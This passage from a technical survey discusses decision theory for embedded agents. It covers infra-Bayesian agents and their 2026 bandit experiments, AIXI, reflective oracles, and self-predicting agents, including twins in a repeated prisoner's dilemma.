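The method fails in one version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. A perfect predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to leave the small box when both are full. Suppose an agent would leave the small box in that case, but would take both boxes if the large one were empty. Murphy can choose the hypothesis that the predictor expected the agent to take both full boxes. The large box is then empty and the agent takes both, so it never faces two full boxes and never observes that the prediction was false. Its worst-case payoff is $1,000, the same as for an agent that always takes both boxes, so it has no reason to leave the small box.

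Mistakes by the predictor can solve this problem if the game repeats. Suppose the predictor fills or empties the large box wrongly in 1% of rounds. In each round that Murphy uses the false prediction, there is a 1% chance that the agent sees a full box and contradicts the prediction. The probability that Murphy can continue to deceive the agent is therefore multiplied by 0.99 each round. However long the game, the extra loss that Murphy can cause is less than 99 times the difference between 1,000 and 1,001,000 dollars. This loss is negligible when averaged over a long game, so leaving the small box is better.

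Gelb's introduction gives a general condition, pseudocausality, under which the best policy in the infra-Bayesian model is also optimal or nearly optimal in the original problem. The condition is roughly that the payoff can't depend on what the agent would do in a situation that never occurs. Some defenders of the theory accept the failure with a perfect predictor, arguing that an agent that sees something impossible under a hypothesis should discard the hypothesis rather than keep acting on it.

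### The implementation of 2026

Aryal and colleagues describe their program as the first proof of concept of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It works only for problems with finitely many outcomes and no states, so an action never changes the situation the agent faces in the next round. Within these limits, the agent can represent its infradistribution by a finite list of extreme pairs, just as a polygon can be described by its corners. The update is linear and never creates new corners. At each step the agent calculates the worst-case value of each policy on a grid, draws an action from the policy with the highest such value, and updates its infradistribution.

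The first test used ordinary bandits, problems in which the agent repeatedly chooses between arms with unknown chances of a reward. When its set contained only one pair, the agent matched a Bayesian agent exactly in four such problems.

In the second test, the chance of a reward could change in every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 per round. Its regret per round is highest when the chances are 0.7 and 0.4, at 0.3. An agent that always pulls the first arm can have a regret of 0.5. But for this comparison, Aryal and colleagues gave the Bayesian agents priors that put all their probability on one combination of extreme values. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

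The third test was Newcomb's problem, with 1 dollar in the transparent box and 10 dollars in the opaque box when it is full. If the predictor's accuracy is 0.9, always taking one box earns 9 dollars on average and always taking both earns 2. The agent took one box when the accuracy was above 0.55 and both when it was below, which is optimal. However, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no Knightian uncertainty to guard against. An agent that maximised ordinary expected payoff over policies would have done the same. The result therefore supports choosing by policy but provides little evidence about worst-case reasoning.

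The last test did involve learning. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In a risky world, the better arm also occasionally paid −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for the two arms but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was safe or risky. The Bayesian agents had priors for both.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
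|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, wrong prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always took the action with the highest expected payoff. Thompson sampling instead acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from the agent's current beliefs. It hardly helped when the prior was wrong, with a median regret of 595.2.

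The figures fit runs of 100 pulls in which the trap goes off 1% of the time. On those assumptions, each pull of the trapped arm yields 9.6 less reward on average than the other arm, and avoiding the better arm in a safe world loses 0.4 per pull. Before the agent has learned anything about the trap, avoiding the better arm raises average reward only if the probability of a risky world is above 0.04. Caution is therefore clearly right when 99% of worlds are risky, but it lowers average reward by about 0.3 per pull when 1% are. The infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm almost every time in that second case.

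### How much caution, and about what

The trap experiment shows both an advantage and a drawback of the worst-case rule. If the true environment fits the hypothesis, the agent's expected payoff is guaranteed to be at least the worst case it calculated. An agent that hoped for the best case would have no such guarantee. But the guaranteed payoff can be too low to be useful. Someone with Knightian uncertainty about a meteor that would kill everyone may find that every action has the same worst case, and so have no basis for choosing between them.

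Infra-Bayesian agents can reduce this problem by giving probabilities to hypotheses and using the worst case only within each one. Suppose two actions are worth 0.8 and 0.3 in normal conditions and nothing if the meteor hits. If the agent gives a probability of 0.05 to the hypothesis that it hits, the actions are worth 0.76 and 0.285. The agent still prefers the first action, because its choice makes no difference if the meteor hits.

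Someone still has to decide which uncertainties to assign probabilities and which to handle by assuming the worst case. In the trap experiment, the agent avoided the better arm under Knightian uncertainty, but it would have preferred that arm if it had assigned the risky world a probability of 0.01. The ranges in the second bandit test were also given in advance, and the guarantee would have failed if they had been wrong. Similarly, the choice between hidden facts and chance in the 2015 model changed what an agent did even when its observations were the same. Infra-Bayesianism makes the task easier in one respect, because a hypothesis only has to get some features of the environment right.

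Computation is also an obstacle, because the program of Aryal and colleagues checks every policy on a grid, which is feasible only for very small problems. They leave large sets of hypotheses, continuous states and decisions over many steps to future work. Their agent's regret also grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so its average regret per round doesn't fall towards zero.

The theory of sequential problems is more developed. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes processes in which each action leads to a set of possible probability distributions over the next state. It gives an algorithm for finding the best policy over a fixed number of steps, and shows that with geometric discounting over an unlimited future, at least one best policy depends only on the current state. It also shows how to replace a much larger process with one of this kind by grouping states and leaving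 the details unspecified, while still guaranteeing a level of performance in the larger process.

Gelb's introduction also reports regret bounds for these processes, and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) studies a related class, robust Markov decision processes. The agent sees the state in both classes, but in the infra-Bayesian model of Newcomb's problem, the state includes the predicted policy, which the agent can't see. This makes planning harder. Even with ordinary probabilities, planning with a hidden state is PSPACE-hard, so computer scientists don't expect any algorithm to solve all such problems quickly.

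## Agents that predict their own actions (2015 to 2026)

An infra-Bayesian agent can use hypotheses that describe only part of its environment. Other researchers keep ordinary probabilities and look for a prior that includes the true environment, even when that environment contains the agent. The fullest account of this approach is *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google. Their agents choose actions using SAEDT, the theory that treats only the next action as evidence.

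### An ideal agent that its own hypotheses leave out

The work starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program can simulate. It gives each one a prior weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long therefore starts with a weight of about 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long starts with about one in a million. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule as percepts arrive, and plans over an unlimited future in which later payoffs count for less.

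No program can calculate AIXI's choices, or even approach them by running for longer and longer. This is acceptable in an ideal, but it means that AIXI gives no weight to worlds that contain agents like itself, because a program that simulated such a world would have to work out what those agents do.

AIXI's hypotheses also take its own actions as given and assign probabilities only to percepts. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into such a room, because each time it plans to behave properly and assumes that it will.

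Suppose the robot gains 1 by cleaning the room, loses 10 by misbehaving there, and has misbehaved on nine out of ten past visits. An agent that predicts its own behaviour from this record values entering the room at 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8.9, while AIXI values it at 1.

### A grain of truth

An agent's prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true environment a positive probability. Write ρ(h) for the probability of a history h averaged over all the agent's hypotheses, and ν(h) for its true probability. If the truth has prior weight w, then

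ρ(h) ≥ w · ν(h) for every history h.

The results below need only an inequality of this kind, with some positive constant in place of w.

For example, suppose the true environment is deterministic and has a prior weight of 1/1,024. The agent's probability for the actual history can then never fall below 1/1,024, however long it gets. That probability is the product of the probabilities the agent gave to each successive event, so at most ten of those can have been one half or less. After the last of these, the agent always gives a probability above one half to the event that happens next.

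David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version in 1962. If the inequality holds, the agent's probabilities for the whole future converge to the true ones, except in a set of histories with probability zero. The theorem doesn't require the environment to stay the same over time, so it also covers environments that contain other learners.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer applied this to repeated games in 1993. They showed that players end up close to a Nash equilibrium if they respond optimally to their beliefs and those beliefs have a grain of truth, meaning that they give some probability to the policies the other players actually follow. This condition is hard to meet. Suppose each of two players has a list of policies that the other might follow. The best response to the first player's list may be missing from the second player's list. Adding it changes the second player's beliefs,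 which may make that player's best response a policy that is missing from the first list. The players need lists that already contain the best responses of agents who use those lists.

### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle, such as whether a given program will ever stop. An ordinary oracle answers questions only about programs that don't consult it, so questions about programs that do require a stronger oracle, and the same limit applies to each stronger oracle in turn.

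In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may call the same oracle. Each question has the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why the oracle must sometimes answer at random, using a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2. It outputs 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if the oracle answers no, so any definite answer is wrong. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r, and the only consistent value is r = 1/2. If the threshold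 were 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 0.7, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may treat the program's probability of outputting 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5. It has to use the same number in all its answers.

Such an oracle lets an agent appear among its own hypotheses, which are all the programs that may call the oracle. The agent can find any program's forecast by asking the oracle whether a probability is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions fix the probability to within 1/1,024. A program with access to the oracle can therefore compute the average forecast, compare the values of two actions, and use the oracle's random answers to break ties. The agent is then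 one of the programs it considers, and so is a world that contains several such agents.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist. Jan Leike and colleagues later showed that a program's answers can converge to those of at least one such oracle, though nobody can tell when the program has settled on its final answer to a question.

### Predicting later actions instead of planning them

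In July 2025, Wyeth proposed an agent that uses a reflective oracle to predict a single sequence containing both its actions and its percepts. He had earlier tried this with AIXI's prior and found that it didn't work well. None of the programs in that prior generates the agent's own actions, so the agent isn't guaranteed to learn to predict them. Adding the oracle provides this guarantee.

After history h, the agent takes the action a with the highest expected sum of discounted payoffs, given h and a. Like an SAEDT agent, it treats only its next action as evidence. But SAEDT assumes that the agent will follow a plan in its later actions, while Wyeth's agent predicts its later actions the same way it predicts percepts. It can therefore learn that it misbehaves in radioactive rooms, and avoid them.

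If the interference always gives every action at least some fixed positive probability, the agent's estimates converge to the true values of its actions, given how it will actually behave afterwards. Its choices then become nearly optimal given that later behavior.

Wyeth also gives an example in which the rule works badly. An agent that swims very well would like to reach another island. It can stay, which is worth 0.5, or jump into the water and then either swim across, which is worth 1, or sink and drown, which is worth 0. An agent following the rule stays ashore if it thinks the probability that it would swim is below one half, and it never finds out that it would have swum. An agent following SAEDT plans to swim, values jumping at 1 and jumps. But it would also plan to behave well in the radioactive room. Wyeth suspects that no rule avoids both problems.

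He tried to show that enough self-trust solves the swimmer's problem. According to his theorem, an agent does nearly as well as possible if it gives nearly all its probability to the true environment combined with its actual policy. He later marked the proof as broken, because the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't take, and he now doubts the theorem is true as stated.

The swimmer example shows how this can fail. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure of the true environment and of its own policy, which is to stay ashore. Nearly all of the remaining 0.1% is on the hypothesis that it jumps in and sinks. Conditioning on jumping rules out the first hypothesis, under which the agent stays. Jumping therefore looks almost certain to end in drowning, even if the agent starts out 99.9999% sure of the first hypothesis. The agent stays ashore, which confirms its belief about its policy, and gets half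 of what it could have had.

Wyeth's agent also needs unlimited computing power, which no agent in an ordinary physical world has. He acknowledged the risk of building a "theory of nothing" and had not yet studied how his agent behaves toward copies of itself.

### One forecast for the agent and its world

Meulemans and colleagues took up the question of copies in November 2025. Their hypotheses are "universes", each of which assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as to its percepts. If w(λ) is the prior weight of universe λ, the agent's overall forecast is

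ρ(h) = Σ w(λ) · λ(h), summed over all universes λ.

A universe replaces the hidden state s used in 2015. The forecast splits into a self-model, ρ(a | h), and an environment model, ρ(e | h, a). The agent updates its weights using both its own actions and what it receives.

An embedded best response is the policy with the highest expected discounted payoff when the percept probabilities come from ρ(e | h, a). This is SAEDT with an unlimited future instead of a fixed lifetime. The definition requires ρ to give every action a positive probability after every history, as Everitt and colleagues required of their model. ρ meets this requirement if it includes one universe in which everything happens at random.

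Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for choosing this theory over causal decision theory. It opens new ways for agents to cooperate, and it fits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions. These reasons matter to someone designing an agent, but they don't help resolve the philosophical dispute. The causal alternative that Meulemans and colleagues describe is the rule under which an agent learns only from its percepts, not SCDT.

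Their main theorem is about a game that the same players repeat forever. It assumes that each player

- sees all past actions and knows its own payoffs
- plays an embedded best response to its own forecast ρ
- gives every action a positive probability after every history
- has a grain of truth about the actual course of the game, including its own behaviour.

Then for any ε above zero, there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the players stay in an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to that player's own beliefs, and the probability those beliefs assign to any event in the remaining play is off by at most ε.

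The proof is short, because the players best respond by assumption and a grain of truth makes their forecasts accurate. Most of the difficulty is in finding a prior that contains a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues also prove a similar result for players who see different things and have to learn their payoffs.

### Twins who don't know that they are twins

The framework's main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents. As in Soares and Fallenstein's version, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents count only the current round's payoff, so they can't cooperate for the sake of later rewards.

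Neither agent knows at first that the other is a copy. Each gives this hypothesis a prior probability α, and otherwise treats the other player's policy as an independent draw from the same prior over policies as its own. Let c be the current probability that the other is a copy, and x the probability that an unrelated player would cooperate next. A copy makes the same choice as the agent, so the values are

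cooperate: 2 · [c + (1 − c) · x]

defect: 1 + 2 · (1 − c) · x.

The difference is 2c − 1, so the agent cooperates when it is more than 50% sure that it is playing a copy.

Matching moves raise c. If the players are copies, a single policy has to produce the history so far, whereas two unrelated players must both happen to produce it. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from the prior would have made those moves. Then

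c = α / (α + (1 − α) · m).

For example, let α be 0.2, and suppose the policy that always defects has a prior probability of 0.1. Suppose also that half of the remaining probability belongs to policies that cooperate in the first round, a quarter to policies that first cooperate in the second round, and so on.

| Round | Probability that the other is a copy | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
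|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.12 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.19 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 1.26 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 1.32 | 1.24 |

Both agents defect three times and cooperate from the fourth round on. By the fifth round, each is 82% sure that it is playing a copy. Against an unrelated player that always defects, the agent loses little by cooperating in the fourth round. It gets 0 instead of 1, learns that the other player isn't a copy, and defects from then on.

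With α at 0.05, the same agents never cooperate. The probability that the other player is a copy rises only towards 0.34, because an unrelated player that has defected for a long time almost certainly always defects, and further defections can't distinguish it from a copy. In general, the agents end up cooperating only if α is greater than m/(1 + m) (here 1/11), where m is the probability that a policy drawn from the prior defects forever against a defector.

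The theorem covers both outcomes. The agents converge to an equilibrium either way, but they earn 2 per round in one and 1 in the other.

Meulemans and colleagues also show that an agent without a self-model can reach the same cooperation if it gives enough prior weight to the hypothesis that its environment copies each of its moves. The threshold for α is the same. This hypothesis is false, because the other player moves independently, but the agent never sees anything that contradicts it. A self-model gives the agent a better reason for that prior weight.

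### Why short programs link similar agents

Their reason is simplicity. Suppose an agent takes 100 bits to describe. A world with two unrelated agents of that size then takes about 200 bits. A world with two copies of the same agent takes perhaps 110, which is 100 for the agent and a few more for an instruction to run the same program again. A prior that favours short programs gives the second world 2^90 times the weight of the first.

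Meulemans and colleagues measure the strength of such a link by dividing the joint weight of a policy and an environment by the product of their separate weights, then taking the logarithm. The result here is about 90 bits. They prove that for any number of bits, some pair has a stronger link, whichever programming language one uses to measure program length.

They also suggest that simplicity justifies a large α, but this doesn't follow from the comparison of the two worlds. The copy hypothesis competes with all unrelated opponents, including very simple ones. In the twin example, α depends on how many bits the instruction "same again" takes, not on the length of the agent's program. Its strongest rival, the policy of always defecting, is also very short, and which of the two is shorter depends on the programming language. If "same again" takes 4 bits and "always defect" takes 3, α is 1/16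 and the threshold is at least 1/9, so the twins defect forever. If the lengths are swapped, α is 1/8 and the threshold can be as low as 1/17, so they may cooperate.

The simplicity of an explanation matters more when the agents have done something complicated. If two players have made the same irregular sequence of 50 moves, a shared program explains this far better than coincidence does.

Wyeth found that with a reflective oracle, it makes little difference in the long run whether an agent has one joint prior over universes or separate priors over policies and environments. Each option's forecast assigns every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other's does. The separate prior over environments includes one that responds to each action exactly as the joint prior predicts, so an agent that starts without the link between its policy and its environment can still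 learn it, though the joint prior gives it a head start.

### A second kind of oracle

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds its agents in two ways. The first uses a reflective oracle, as Wyeth's proposal does, but allows the agents to plan over the whole future. The second uses a new oracle that answers questions only about the agent's overall forecast, such as "Given this history, is the probability that the next bit is 1 greater than p?" That forecast averages over programs that may consult the oracle. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent oracle of this kind exists.

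A reflective oracle assigns arbitrary outputs to programs that never finish, and these outputs influence the agent's forecast. The new oracle avoids this by leaving those programs out.

All agents must share one prior, and each program must set a limit on its number of queries before it starts making them for its next bit of output. An agent can't evaluate an endless plan with a limited number of queries, so it looks k steps ahead, accepts a small error, and relies on its self-model for everything later. If k grows without limit and the error shrinks to zero, such agents still converge to an equilibrium, in which each policy is close to a best response.

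For any fixed k, Meulemans and colleagues construct an environment and a choice of programming language for which the agent never approaches its best response, even though its prior has a grain of truth. To see the difficulty, suppose the swim is longer and takes five strokes. An agent that plans two steps ahead can count on jumping in and making the first stroke, but if it doubts that it would make the other four, it stays ashore.

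### Beliefs about actions the agent never takes

A grain of truth makes the agent's forecasts accurate for the histories that actually occur, but it doesn't correct the agent's beliefs about histories that don't occur. Suppose one button gives a reward of 0.1, a second gives 0.9, and the agent is certain that the second gives nothing. The agent presses the first button forever, which is optimal given its beliefs, and it never sees evidence against them because it gets the 0.1 it expects each time.

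Meulemans and colleagues prove that this is true in general when agents have to learn their payoffs. In any environment, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. We therefore can't infer how much agents earn from the fact that they have reached such an equilibrium. Agents whose prior gives weight to many possibilities have some reason to experiment, but earlier work found that this reason is often too weak to overcome a belief that a new action will be disastrous. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that agents explore more actively, for example by Thompson sampling, but leave adapting such methods to future work.

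Knowing the payoffs doesn't remove the problem, because an agent can still be wrong about how others would respond. If an agent in the prisoner's dilemma is certain that both players will cooperate, defecting has probability zero, so its value is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues define this value as a limit. They condition on defecting in forecasts that give it a small positive probability, then let that probability shrink to zero.

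The result depends on which forecasts they start from. Suppose mutual cooperation has probability 1 − ε and mutual defection has probability ε. If the agent defects, the other player certainly defects too, however small ε is, so defecting is worth 1 and the agent prefers to cooperate. If the probability ε is instead assigned to the agent defecting while the other player cooperates, defecting is worth 3 and the agent defects. As ε goes to 0, both forecasts approach certainty of mutual cooperation, but only the first supports cooperating.

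Learning makes this worse. As the self-model becomes accurate, the probabilities of the actions the agent doesn't take approach zero, and its choice depends increasingly on tiny probabilities that it never tests. Wyeth raises a similar question about an agent that reads its own source code. His prior gives every finite history a positive probability, so the calculation always gives an answer, but he leaves open how extremely small probabilities affect the agent's choices.

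Meulemans and colleagues also define a stricter standard, the embedded equilibrium, in which all players use a common distribution q to judge what would happen if one of them did something that its policy never does. Mutual cooperation between the twins is an equilibrium if q links them, but not otherwise. They prove that players with identical forecasts converge to behaviour close to an approximate equilibrium of this kind. But q has to come from outside, either from a designer or from known facts such as kinship.

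### Action or policy

In the version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can look inside the opaque box, SAEDT assigned looking a value of $501,000, while SPEDT assigned it a more accurate value of $11,000.

Learning can correct the SAEDT agent's error. Suppose the agent has to look in every round of a long series, with a new prediction each time, and cares only about the current round. It always takes both boxes after looking, so it finds the opaque box full about 1% of the time. If its prior has a grain of truth, its forecast of what it will see converges to that frequency, and it learns to value the round at 11,000 without conditioning on its whole policy. But if the agent may decline to look, it prefers not to look from the start, so it never learns how badly looking turns out.

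An accurate forecast doesn't change what the agent does once the box is open, so the agent still takes both boxes. It also still refuses to pay in a single counterfactual mugging.
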